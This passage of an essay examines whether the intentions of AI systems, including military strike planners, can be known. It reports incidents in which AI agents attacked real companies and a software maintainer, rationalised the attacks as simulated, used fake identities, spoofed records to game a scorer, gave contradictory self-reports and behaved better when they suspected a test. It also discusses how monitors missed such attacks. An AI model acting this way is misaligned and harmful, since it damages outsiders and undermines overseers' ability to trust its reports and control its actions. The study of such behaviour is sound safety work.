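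Approval can also mean little for reasons unrelated to hidden aims. Keating cites a CNN report from September 2026 about false intelligence from an AI system during the American war with Iran. An article in War Room (2026), the online journal of the U.S. Army War College, argues that the American military's plans for human decision-making rest on unrealistic assumptions about how people will think and work alongside advanced AI. An officer with ten seconds per target would gain little from even a perfect explanation of the system's aims, so interpretability could close Maoz's gap and still leave her without real control.

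### The depot and the hospital in numbers

The strike on the depot is based on an example of Maoz's. The figures below are invented.

The planner can choose a heavy strike that will damage the hospital or a light one that will not. It estimates that the heavy strike has a 92 percent chance of destroying the depot and the light one a 60 percent chance. It recommends the heavy strike, and the officer sees "92 percent".

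The difference could have two explanations. Perhaps either strike would start a fire that could destroy the depot, and the heavy strike does better only because the damaged hospital draws the fire crews away. Or perhaps the heavy strike's explosions destroy the depot before any crew could reach it, while the light strike's explosions are too weak to destroy it.

| Estimated chance of destroying the depot | The crews make the difference | The explosions make the difference |
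|---|---|---|
| Heavy strike as planned | 92% | 92% |
| Light strike as planned | 60% | 60% |
| Light strike if the crews are already elsewhere | 92% | 60% |
| Heavy strike if the crews go to the depot anyway | 60% | 92% |

The first two rows are the same in both columns, so the officer could compare the two plans and still not know why the planner prefers the heavy strike. She needs the estimates in the last two rows.

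If the crews make the difference, the light strike would be just as good if something else drew them away. The planner therefore intended to draw them away, by the test that Ward and colleagues propose. It also intended the damage to the hospital, since the light strike would reach 92 percent if the hospital would suffer the same damage anyway. The damage was a means, like the deaths in the terror bomber's plan, so the planner had direct intent.

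If the explosions make the difference, the light strike would stay at 60 percent even if the damage or the absence of the crews were guaranteed. In that case, the damage was a side effect. A planner would have oblique intent if its own estimates showed that the damage was almost certain, but it would have no intent of either kind towards the hospital if its map showed a warehouse there.

A real plan may have several advantages. Suppose the heavy strike also takes a route that avoids an anti-aircraft gun. The safer route accounts for 20 of the 32 percentage points between the two strikes, and the absence of the fire crews accounts for the other 12. If the crews were already elsewhere, the light strike would reach only 72 percent and the planner would still recommend the heavy one. An officer who tested only that change might conclude that the hospital was not among the planner's reasons. But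 the light strike matches the heavy one only when both the gun and the crews are absent, so both advantages were among its reasons, as the tax deduction was among Alice's reasons for giving to charity.

To tell a means from a side effect, then, the officer would need to know whether the planner's calculation includes the hospital and the fire crews, and how changing each one affects its estimates. If the planner is a conventional simulation with a setting for the fire crews, an engineer can change it and rerun the simulation. A neural network that turns maps and reports into a recommendation may have no such setting, and its builders may not know whether it takes fire crews into account.

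### The case for measuring behaviour

A reply to Maoz on LessWrong in 2026 argues that talk of a machine's intentions misdirects researchers. Its main example is the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which a preliminary military investigation attributed to outdated intelligence. According to the reply, the AI system involved had no hidden objective. It was a statistical system working from old data, and engineers can measure how often such a system fails.

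The reply recommends breaking a targeting system into small parts and testing each one publicly, under realistic conditions and against deliberate attempts to make it fail. One part might estimate civilian damage, and engineers would measure how often it missed damage. Another might only warn that a picture was older than the latest confirmed information about a site. The army would also measure how much civilian harm its human analysts and commanders cause, and use an AI component only if it did better at the same task. The reply also supports interpretability as a way to take a complicated mechanism apart, and treats any explanation of the machine's reasons as a hypothesis to test.

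A check on the age of the data could catch the old map's error before the strike, without anyone having to settle whether machines have minds. A separate estimate of civilian damage would also help if the planner was using the hospital, because the officer would see the likely damage and could refuse the strike, whatever the planner's reason.

The reason still affects what the planner does next. Suppose the officer refuses the strike and forbids any damage to hospitals. If the damage was a side effect, the planner looks for another way to destroy the depot. If it was a means of drawing off the fire crews, the planner may look for something else that would draw them off, such as a block of flats, because the order leaves that goal in place.

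An error rate can also hide the difference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one test site in a hundred has a hospital close enough that wrecking it would draw off the fire crews, and that a planner does so every time, in 1 percent of tests. A second planner also wrecks a hospital in 1 percent of tests, but because 1 percent of its maps are wrong. If the army then fights in a city where half the depots stand near hospitals, the first planner's rate rises to 50 percent, while the second planner's stays near 1 percent if its maps of the city are no worse. Tests that compared sites with and without hospitals would reveal the first planner's pattern. The reply's call for tests suited to each task allows for this comparison, but someone would have to think of making it.

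### What testing outputs could reveal

A single recommendation cannot show whether the damage was a means. A well-designed set of tests might show it, if the testers already suspect that the fire crews affect the planner's choice. They could give the planner reports in which the crews are away at another fire, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether it switches to the light strike.

*Scheming evals mislead in both directions*, another LessWrong post, applies this approach to a common test of whether AI models protect their own goals. In the usual scenario, the developers are about to replace the model's goal with a harmful one, so a model that resists might be protecting itself or preventing harm. The post describes four versions, in which there is a threat to the model's goal, a threat of harm, both, or neither. In the most informative version, the model keeps its goal while the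 developers deploy a harmful successor beside it. A model that acts only to protect itself should then do nothing. For the depot, testers could separately vary whether a hospital is nearby and whether the fire crews are available.

Such tests compare explanations that somebody has already thought of. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a more general limit. Let *θ* and *θ′* stand for two accounts of what a system is really set to do, and let *P* be the probability of each possible set of test results *D*. If

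*P*_θ(*D*) = *P*_θ′(*D*) for every *D* that the tests could produce,

then no way of analysing the results can tell the two accounts apart, even if the system would behave very differently outside the tests. In the depot example, *θ* might be a planner that uses hospitals and *θ′* one that doesn't. They would give identical results if no test site had a hospital near it.

More varied tests would separate those two planners, but they help less with a system that can recognise a test. Such a system could behave well in every test and differently elsewhere, and Santos-Grueiro shows that passing the tests would not distinguish it from a system that behaves well everywhere. To show that such a system is possible, he trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, that complied perfectly when its prompt openly signalled a test and behaved differently when the signal was only implicit. This is not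 evidence that any military system works this way. He accepts that tests can find failures and set limits on how a system behaves under the conditions tested.

Output testing could therefore expose the planner's use of the hospital, but clean results could not rule it out. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives another reason to examine how a model reaches its answers. Even a tool that correctly answered every yes-or-no question about a model's behaviour would not be enough, because investigators would still have to know which questions to ask. The officer would probably never ask about fire crews unless something in the planner's reasoning pointed to them.

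Examining a system's internal activity can show that it has registered information without showing that the system uses it, so Friedman and Duede want researchers to study behaviour too. A planner could register where the fire crews are without using that information, as some language models register a coming rhyme without using it. If researchers found the crews' locations in the planner's internal activity, they would still have to move the crews and see whether the recommendation changed.

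## What attempts to read AI systems' intentions have found

An officer who wants to know what her AI planner is aiming at could have engineers examine its internal activity, ask it directly, or study its past behavior. In 2026 researchers tried all three on AI systems. They learned a good deal about what the systems had registered and how hard it was to divert them from a task, but less about why they behaved as they did.

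### An agent's map of its surroundings

A research group called Project Telos looked for a goal in a setting simple enough to check every step. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, move through a grid to a goal square. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. The researchers ran it ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

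The model took the best available step 97 percent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 percent of the time on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not simply heading for a particular corner.

In another version, the model had to fetch a key to open a door on its way, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong steps took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with its instructions.

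A wrong step can also come from a mistake about where things are, as with the planner with an old map. To tell the two causes apart, the researchers trained probes to work out from the model's internal activity what was on each square. The better probe was right about 70 percent of the time. On average it placed the model and the goal less than two steps from their true positions, though it often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal.

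The researchers then calculated the best step on this decoded map. On average, 82.5 percent of the model's steps were right on the decoded map, including 58 percent of those that were wrong on the real grid. Many of the errors therefore look like mistakes about location rather than the pursuit of a different goal. The 58 percent partly reflects chance, however, because even a random step will often be right on a slightly different map. In most conditions, the steps matched the real grid a little better than the decoded one, so the probe had probably missed something that the model used.

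Another probe predicted the model's next ten steps all at once. It got the first step right 66 percent of the time using the model's activity from just after its written reasoning, and 42 percent using activity from before. At best, it got all of the first five steps right in only 7 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. The first probe, which read the map, was less accurate after the reasoning, falling from 75 to 60 percent. An engineer who looked into the planner just before it gave its recommendation might see its next step more clearly than its goal.

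How the model used its map is also uncertain. The researchers replaced some of its internal activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's choice of steps only when they did it at every layer of the network at once. Although they could read the map at a single layer, they could not show that the model relied on it there.

Arghal and colleagues set the goal themselves, so they knew what to look for. Their earlier blog post, *Introducing Project Telos*, describes a harder case, in which a system seems incompetent but has a coherent sense of distance and direction to a different target. The officer would need a method that works in that case, since nobody will have told her the other target.

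### Words that a model is ready to say

Anthropic's researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens, which works without anyone naming a goal in advance. The tool, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, lists the words a model is ready to output, whether or not it outputs them.

At each token, a language model holds a long list of numbers, which every layer of the network updates. The last layer's version determines the scores of the possible next tokens. Let *h*(*t*) be the list at some middle layer and token *t*, and *z*(*t′*) the list at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The researchers measured how a small change in *h* would alter *z* and averaged the result over many positions in a thousand texts:

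*J* = E[∂*z*(*t′*) / ∂*h*(*t*)]

Multiplying the list *h* by *J* estimates what *h* would contribute to the last layer in an average text. The network's usual final step turns that estimate into a ranking of words. Without the averaging, the lens's output would mix what the model is generally ready to write about with what it is about to write in one text.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as it did so. The lens also picked out signs of bad behaviour, showing "secretly" and "trick" in a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code. In some safety tests, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed those representations, the model showed harmful tendencies it had not shown before, so its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising that it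 was being tested.

Another experiment suggests that such words affect what a model does. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing those representations undid most of the improvement.

The researchers describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it covers only ideas that fit into a single token, and in roughly the first third of the network its lists are mostly noise. A model can also produce fluent text and draw many routine inferences when the researchers suppress everything the lens detects, so the lens might miss an aim that works through such processing.

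It also produces words rather than statements. If "fire" and "crew" appeared while the planner was choosing a strike, an engineer would not know whether the planner's goal was to draw the crews away or to keep them safe, but would know to test for both.

### When a model's account of itself can be trusted

*Verbalizable Representations* also offers an explanation of when models can describe their own workings. A model can report only the small part of its processing that is in a form that can be put into words. It may therefore leave out what influenced its answer, as models did when they justified a wrong answer without mentioning the nudge that had led them to it.

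Even when a model can state the relevant facts, its account may depend on what it has already done. Anthropic learned this from an incident it disclosed in July 2026, in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In its written reasoning, Claude often called the internet a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that Claude had attacked because it believed this. In September Anthropic withdrew that conclusion and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

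By then it had tested those statements in several ways, above all in an incident involving Mythos 5. The researchers took each piece of information the model had received during the attack and showed it, without the rest of the record, to a fresh copy of the model. The fresh copies judged that 79 percent of the pieces came from real systems. The model was therefore able to read the evidence correctly, but during the attack it clearly recognised a sign of the real internet after only 1 in 100 of its actions.

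The researchers also stopped the record at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88 percent of answers. The figure later fell almost to zero and stayed there while the model did the most harm, then rose to between 30 and 40 percent after the model condensed its work into a new summary. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of answers to an ordinary question, but in 27 percent when the question came as a private note that the operators would not see.

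When the system did admit some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was carrying on. In 56 percent of cases it took back the admission and said that everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent. Anthropic points out that when two of the system's answers contradict each other, at least one cannot be an honest report of what it believed.

Confessions are not much more reliable as evidence. Researchers told a second model in the incidents, which Anthropic used only for internal research, that it had explained away inconvenient evidence, and asked whether this was biased. The model conceded at least some bias every time, but the question was leading, and models often agree with whoever is questioning them. The same model said in 75 percent of answers that it would not proceed against a target it knew to be real. In nearly all of those answers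 it continued the task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated.

Anthropic compared some of these statements with the models' internal activity, which a tool turned into a paragraph of English. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool's text described them as real. This would be strong evidence of a hidden belief if the tool were reliable, but its output is sometimes fabricated, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than its tools for reading internal activity, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting reasoning and answers.

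Together, the experiments suggest that a model's answer is most accurate when the question concerns a fact, the model sees the evidence fresh, and no half-finished task depends on the reply. A question about the model's own reasons, asked late in a task, meets none of these conditions.

### Why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

After an incident, investigators can compare what a system said with what it did. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI first reported that the agents did this to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder.

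METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. According to its report of 26 August, summarised in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

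The order of events supports this. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task. They then spent days working on ways to get the scorer to accept it. By the reasoning of Ward and colleagues, an agent that wanted only the answers should have stopped once it could produce them. The cheat guaranteed the answers, much as an experimenter would have done, but the agents carried on. They apparently expected the scorer to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. This evidence covers only the agents that knew about the cheat, but it is better than anything they wrote about their own motives.

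METR's case has other weaknesses. Seven percent of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, according to noze. The agents' reasoning suggests that they meant these fakes for the automated scorer and seldom tried to hide from people, but part of the evidence for this comes from the same records. METR also used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to read much of the material, and at least one of its summaries did not make clear that an action was malicious. METR could not rerun the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, so it could not test, for example, whether the agents would lose interest in Hugging Face if they were given a copy of the scorer.

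The investigation was also not meant to explain how the agents had come to care so much about their scores. METR had called for wider inquiries soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, before METR published its own report. The Decoder reported that METR wanted companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones examined to find the "motives" behind them and how training and deployment produced those motives. This is close to the science of AI intentions that Maoz wants.

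### What drove Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute could rerun Mythos 5, the model it was investigating. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that at the beginning of August the institute was still unsure when the model had understood that its attack on a software maintainer was real. Eleven weeks later, the institute published the replays in which the model kept attacking even though it said, when asked, that a real person would suffer.

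Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for calling the maintainer simulated, and listed 15 kinds that were clearly invalid. The model sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although the year really was 2026. It also argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution.

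All the clearly invalid reasons supported the conclusion that would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 also gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability probably didn't cause them. Järviniemi and colleagues infer that it engaged in "motivated reasoning", probably to finish its task, though they admit that this is hard to establish. The maintainer really was a person, which weakens the inference because bad arguments are easier to overlook when their conclusion is true. The invalid reasons may therefore have been less one-sided than they seem.

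Anthropic's September replays of the other Mythos 5 incident point the same way. The researchers edited the record at or near the points where the model turned to harmful actions and let it continue:

| What the researchers added | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Signs that the systems were real | Said they might be real in 88% of runs, up from 11%, but acted outside the exercise about as often as before |
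| A line stating outright that the system was on the public internet | Always abandoned its original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of runs |
| A reminder of the task's limits, as the latest message | Stopped in 90% of runs |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of runs |

Mythos 5 gave up that route when it learned for certain that a system was real, a discovery that should have encouraged it if it had wanted to damage real companies. Its behaviour fits an aim of finishing the exercise, with too little concern about who got hurt. Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents. Tests of Anthropic's research model gave similar evidence. When researchers offered the model a way to end the exercise without penalty, it gave up in every run within four turns of finding that its target had gone offline.

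Neither group could say where this disposition came from. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task, but they had no access to details of the training. Anthropic, which did have access, found some biased reasoning in its training records, but it did not become more common during training, which counts against the simplest version of that explanation.

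In October, Anthropic and the institute published their assessments of the attack on the maintainer on the same day. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic found severe overreach and dishonesty, including the use of fake identities. Finding that the model was dishonest towards the maintainer does not settle whether it had also misled itself about who he was. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they know they are being tested.

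There is evidence that later models behave better because of their training, and also that they behave better because they suspect a test. Anthropic found in September that more training on good conduct reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises and found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, while three later Anthropic models did so in 1 percent or less. But Mythos 5 wrote that it might be in a test of its conduct in only 2 percent of runs, and the later models wrote this much more often. The institute therefore declined to credit the improvement to training.

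The same exercises show that a clean record can reveal little about intent. Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both had an attack rate of zero. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles. If those reasons are accurate, GPT-5.5 might well attack when the obstacles are smaller.

### What a commander could learn beforehand

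These investigators knew which event they had to explain, and some had weeks to do it. An officer deciding whether to approve a strike may have only minutes, and she does not know which fact about the plan will turn out to matter.

She does have one advantage over a captain who commands a lieutenant. The planner is a program, so before anyone carries out its decision, her staff can copy it and rerun the decision with the fire crews in a different place.

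A single replay would tell them very little. When Anthropic's research model recognised the name of a real company during the original incident, it broke off its attack, which looked like restraint. In replays from the same point, it broke off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. Rare faults are just as easy to miss. If a planner goes wrong in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs will all look fine is

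(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A planner that goes wrong in one run out of 20 has about a 60 percent chance of getting through ten replays without a fault. To bring that chance below 5 percent, the staff would need 59 faultless replays for each fact they wanted to vary.

The copy must also take the replay to be real. In the institute's simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated. Models can also mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that a model reasoned as if it were in a simulation in 0.76 percent of the company's real internal use. A planner that made this error could recommend a real strike in the belief that nobody would die.

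Longer studies can take place before an army buys or deploys a machine. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that it attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such a result could persuade an army to keep a machine away from certain missions, but it would not explain why the machine made a particular recommendation. These tests also have gaps. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of how Mythos 5 would behave, because they had never included a hacking exercise with mixed evidence about whether it was real and no solution within the rules.

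If the officer wants to question the planner, the Mythos 5 results suggest doing so when it first settles on a plan, before it has worked for hours to carry it out. She could also show the same reports to a fresh copy that has no plan to defend and ask it what stands next to the depot. Her staff would first have to measure how often a fresh copy reports hospitals that aren't there, because frequent false alarms would make its answers useless. They could also use the Jacobian lens to find further questions in the time available, if the army has access to the network's internal activity, which a company that rents out its model may not allow.

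She may also be able to stop a harmful action without knowing the reason for it. Anthropic tested several automatic monitors on its incidents. Monitors that read the written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led them to classify the surroundings as simulated. Newer monitors that can block an action while it is under way caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Such a monitor could hold up the strike on the depot regardless of what the planner intended with the fire crews, but only if it treated damage to a hospital as a reason to intervene.

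## Whether a machine can be a subordinate under mission command

Besides blocking harmful actions, a captain's subordinate needs to show disciplined initiative, as the lieutenant did when the bridge fell. Military writers disagree about whether a machine could do this. They have argued mainly from doctrine and imagined cases, so it helps to compare their claims with experiments on AI models and army officers.

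### Bunker's verdicts and a later revision

Robert Bunker, an international security specialist, assessed armed robots against the principles of mission command in a 2020 paper for the Association of the United States Army (AUSA), *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*. He argues that mission command applies only to people commanding people, because machines decide by calculation, whereas people also feel love, fear, comradeship and hate. According to AUSA, Bunker wanted a full review of how machines would fit the doctrine, because "no military theorists imagined armed robot systems" when they developed it.

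His verdicts on the separate principles were less sweeping. Hepworth and colleagues list them and then give their own, based on more recent AI:

| Principle | What it asks for | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | Commander and subordinate have confidence in each other | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Both see the problem and its risks in the same way | Yes and no | Yes, in a functional sense |
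| Commander's intent | The purpose and end state guide the subordinate | Yes and no | Yes |
| Mission orders | The order gives the result and leaves the method open | Yes and no | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | The subordinate departs from the plan but stays within the intent | Yes and no | Yes, within set limits |
| Competence | The subordinate can do the task | Yes | Not reassessed |
| Risk acceptance | Someone weighs the risks and acts decisively | Yes | Yes |

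The "yes and no" in each row reflects a different concern. People and machines can share a technical picture of a task, but researchers disagree about whether this extends to moral questions. An intent statement can limit what a machine may do, but the confusion of battle makes the statement harder to apply. A simple order translates well, but a broad mission implies many unstated tasks. A machine with initiative is more likely to misread the intent and overstep it as its surroundings become more complicated.

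Hepworth and colleagues changed the verdict on intent to yes because an intent statement gives planning software the goal and limits it needs. They accept that a machine does not understand a mission as a person does, but they think it can have a working model of the mission and that this is enough. They agree with Bunker that a commander can gain confidence in a machine from its record, but that the machine cannot trust her in return.

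A subordinate's trust in the commander may matter less when the subordinate is a machine. A lieutenant who expects the captain to blame him for a failed gamble will wait for orders, so he has to trust her before he will act on his own initiative. A machine has no career to protect. Its training could still make it too timid or too bold, but the captain could not fix that by earning its trust.

The verdict on risk acceptance is yes in both assessments, but it is easier to doubt. In Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues follow, commanders must weigh the risk of acting against the risk of waiting. A machine can estimate both risks, but accepting a risk also means answering for the result, which a person still has to do.

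### A vehicle sent to save a wounded soldier

Hepworth and colleagues support their conclusions with a fictional example. An attack leaves a soldier unconscious and in urgent need of surgery, and enemy air defences rule out evacuation by air. The commander instead uses an uncrewed ground vehicle, telling it aloud what the evacuation must achieve and what limits apply.

The vehicle offers three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, and the most concealed is steep and slow. The commander chooses the third, which is partly under trees, and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report if its risk of detection rises above the normal limit, and must report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. It gives a back brief and sets off.

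The vehicle slows down because dust from the dry track makes it easier to see. This adds 2 to 3 percent to the journey, and the vehicle tells the commander. It then meets a fallen tree, and the detour adds 7 percent. Its message about the detour does not get through, so it sends a second message explaining that it is out of contact and takes the detour at once to save time. The commander receives the news later and approves, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

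Like the lieutenant at the fallen bridge, the vehicle departs from its instructions to serve their purpose. But the example only describes what success would look like. It assumes that the vehicle chooses well and that it has passed months of training and certification for such missions, a step real armies would find difficult.

Suppose two vehicles reach the fallen tree and take the same detour. One does so because the soldier needs surgery and the track is blocked. The other has learned in training that it scores well by arriving, and it breaks any limit in its way once nobody can object. Both send the same message, so the commander approves both decisions and gives both vehicles more freedom next time. To tell them apart, testers would need missions in which breaking a limit does not help the casualty.

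Hepworth and colleagues use their example to argue for "meaningful human command". Much of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns meaningful human control, the requirement that a person be able to oversee a weapon system and intervene. They object that this requirement assumes a working radio link and enough time to use it. An enemy will try to jam the link, and a commander who must supervise every turn in the road loses the speed the machine offered. Under meaningful human command, she sets the purpose, the limits and the points at which the machine must consult her, and the machine works out the rest. People remain accountable through the unit's existing chain of command.

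S. K. Devitt had introduced the term in 2023 for instructions a commander gives in advance about what a weapon may do in various situations, much as patients leave instructions about their medical care. Hepworth and colleagues instead tie it to mission command, so that the machine receives a purpose to work from and can divide its mission among other machines.

If the commander cannot step in during the mission, she needs stronger grounds for trusting the machine before it starts. Hepworth and colleagues don't think anyone can predict what a machine will do in every circumstance. They propose shaping its choices beforehand through limits and preferences that reflect the law, ethics and doctrine that guide the commander. They also report that research on shared understanding between people and robots has measured only the human side. No one has settled how to define a machine's understanding,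 let alone measure it. This is a gap in their proposal, because the proposal changes the verdict on shared understanding to yes.

They also warn that soldiers may see purposes in a machine that aren't there. In another of their invented cases, a supply vehicle always stays close to the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its training has led it to favour the radio beacon it recognises best. The soldiers might think it has grown fond of him. A commander could make the same mistake about a vehicle that seems determined to save her soldier.

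Armies might also refuse to delegate this much even to a machine that could be trusted with it. For *From Tools to Teammates*, Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021) interviewed 17 Australian Army officers, from majors to a major general. They argue that the use of such machines depends on officers' beliefs and habits as well as on what the machines can do. They cite the French Army of 1940, whose tanks were in many respects better than Germany's, but whose officers doubted that conscripts could carry out an armoured offensive.

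### The objection that machines cannot interpret intent

James Johnson, who studies international relations at the University of Aberdeen, doubts that better machines would solve the problem. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) builds on John Boyd's account of decision-making as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. When people orient, they make sense of what they have observed by using their culture, their experience and whatever has just changed, an ability Johnson thinks machines lack.

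Johnson argues that machine learning, because it finds patterns in past examples, does worst when examples are scarce or the situation is new. War produces both conditions, since the enemy is trying to break whatever rules the last battle seemed to follow. People can guess at the best explanation for something unexpected and adapt. Johnson also says machines cannot supply human traits such as commanders' intentions and moral leadership. He therefore wants people with initiative and empathy present even for routine tasks in combat, where an accident can still kill people.

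Johnson also worries about the people who work with such machines. Officers under stress tend to defer to a machine's judgement, and the more they defer, the less prepared they may be when it fails. Mission command also depends on small-unit leaders interpreting the generals' plans and reporting back on how well those plans are working. Johnson fears this exchange would weaken if machines came between the leaders and the generals.

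Annett and Giordano (2025) similarly state in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* that present systems "cannot yet accurately interpret intent" or judge the moral weight of consequences. Both work at the U.S. National Defense University, though the views are their own. They would give more freedom to systems that sort intelligence, but would require a person to evaluate and approve anything that involves choosing or attacking a target.

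Much of this evidence is old. Johnson's article appeared in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. His examples include a program that played the computer game StarCraft II, another that flew simulated dogfights, and a planned assistant for deciding which casualties to treat first. None of them was a general-purpose language model that could take an order in plain English. Annett and Giordano wrote three years later. They criticise the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons for relying on an appraisal of the technology that is three to five years old, but they cite two book chapters from 2020 for their own claim about intent.

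Some of Johnson's points are out of date, though that doesn't make his conclusion false. He expected machines to lack flexibility and creativity in situations their designers had not planned for. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face showed plenty of both, and so did Mythos 5 when it invented people to put pressure on a software maintainer. These systems had initiative but lacked the discipline that mission command also requires.

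Johnson also warned that an algorithm may keep pursuing a goal that no longer suits the situation. That fits the Hugging Face agents' long pursuit of the scorer's approval. His doubts about moral judgement don't depend on how old his examples are either. He argues that nobody can encode everything people care about, such as mercy, and a machine's ability to write fluently about mercy doesn't refute that argument.

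### Sharing a purpose and acting on it

Bunker objects that a machine cannot share the feelings and values behind an order, but Hepworth and colleagues ask only that a machine subordinate act reliably within the commander's purpose.

Shared values are useful in practice because no order lists everything a commander cares about. The captain never told the lieutenant to keep forty trucks out of a refugee camp, and she didn't need to, because he has much the same idea as she does of what a crossing is worth. She depends on him to weigh things roughly as she would in cases she never mentioned. But he need not care about this particular mission. A lieutenant who thinks the whole campaign is pointless can still get the convoy over the river without giving the captain cause for complaint. In people, much of this shared judgment comes from upbringing and feeling. Bunker may be right that machines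 have no such feelings, but he would need a further argument to show that nothing else could take their place.

Reliability is also hard to establish. The captain issues an intent statement instead of a rulebook because she can't list every situation that her plan did not foresee. For the same reason, testers can't try the machine in all of those situations, so a perfect test record is not enough to show that it is reliable.

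The captain therefore needs a machine whose behaviour still follows the purpose when circumstances change. A functionalist would say such a machine understands the purpose and Searle would say it doesn't, but the captain could command it either way.

This requires the machine both to recognise what its commander wants and to act on it. Kwon's study of people sharing their work found that language models can recognise what a person wants without acting on it. The messages in each pair ended in the same words, such as an announcement that a birdhouse now worked, and differed only in the sentence before. In one message the sender was proud of the birdhouse, and in the other he wanted to hear about its flaws.

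Kwon wrote eight versions of each opening, trained a probe on seven and tested it on the eighth, so the probe could not succeed by memorising phrases. In Qwen2.5-3B, a small Chinese model, the probe identified the sender's wish every time. A classifier based only on which words appeared was right 48 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

A second experiment is closer to a commander's case, because she often leaves part of her intent unstated. The senders mentioned only a circumstance, such as that the object was a birthday present for their mother or was going into a portfolio. Across the six models, the probe identified what the senders wanted with 87 to 95 percent accuracy. The word-based classifier reached 65 percent, so some of the information was in the wording, but the models had inferred more.

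The models' replies were less impressive. Three of the six respected a wish for recognition only 57 to 65 percent of the time and otherwise gave unrequested advice. The other three respected it 82 to 93 percent of the time. Kwon raised the three weaker models' rates to between 85 and 98 percent by strengthening an internal direction linked to the sender's wish, though a plain instruction worked about as well.

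At the strength needed to correct the behaviour, steering could also make a model offer recognition to someone who had explicitly asked for criticism. A machine that gives more weight to the purpose it infers may give less to its explicit orders. Disciplined initiative requires balancing the two, and the captain would want to know how a machine balances them before she sends it out of radio range.

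*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) found a similar gap on planning tasks between the information models hold and the information they use. A probe that read the models' internal activity judged whether a proposed answer was valid with 66 percent accuracy on average, while the models' own verdicts were right 50 percent of the time. On some of the harder tasks, the probe was right only about 58 percent of the time. Better prompts can help a model use what it has already worked out, but they help less when the internal information is poor.

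The usual caution about probes applies here too, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) raises it for models told to answer falsely. Kwon's steering experiments partly address it. But the direction that changed the replies came from a later layer than the one where the probe worked best, so he says only that it is closely tied to what the probe read.

These were small models, and responding to a birdhouse is much easier than responding to a battle, but the results still count against the claim that no machine can interpret intent.

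### How often people act as their commander intended

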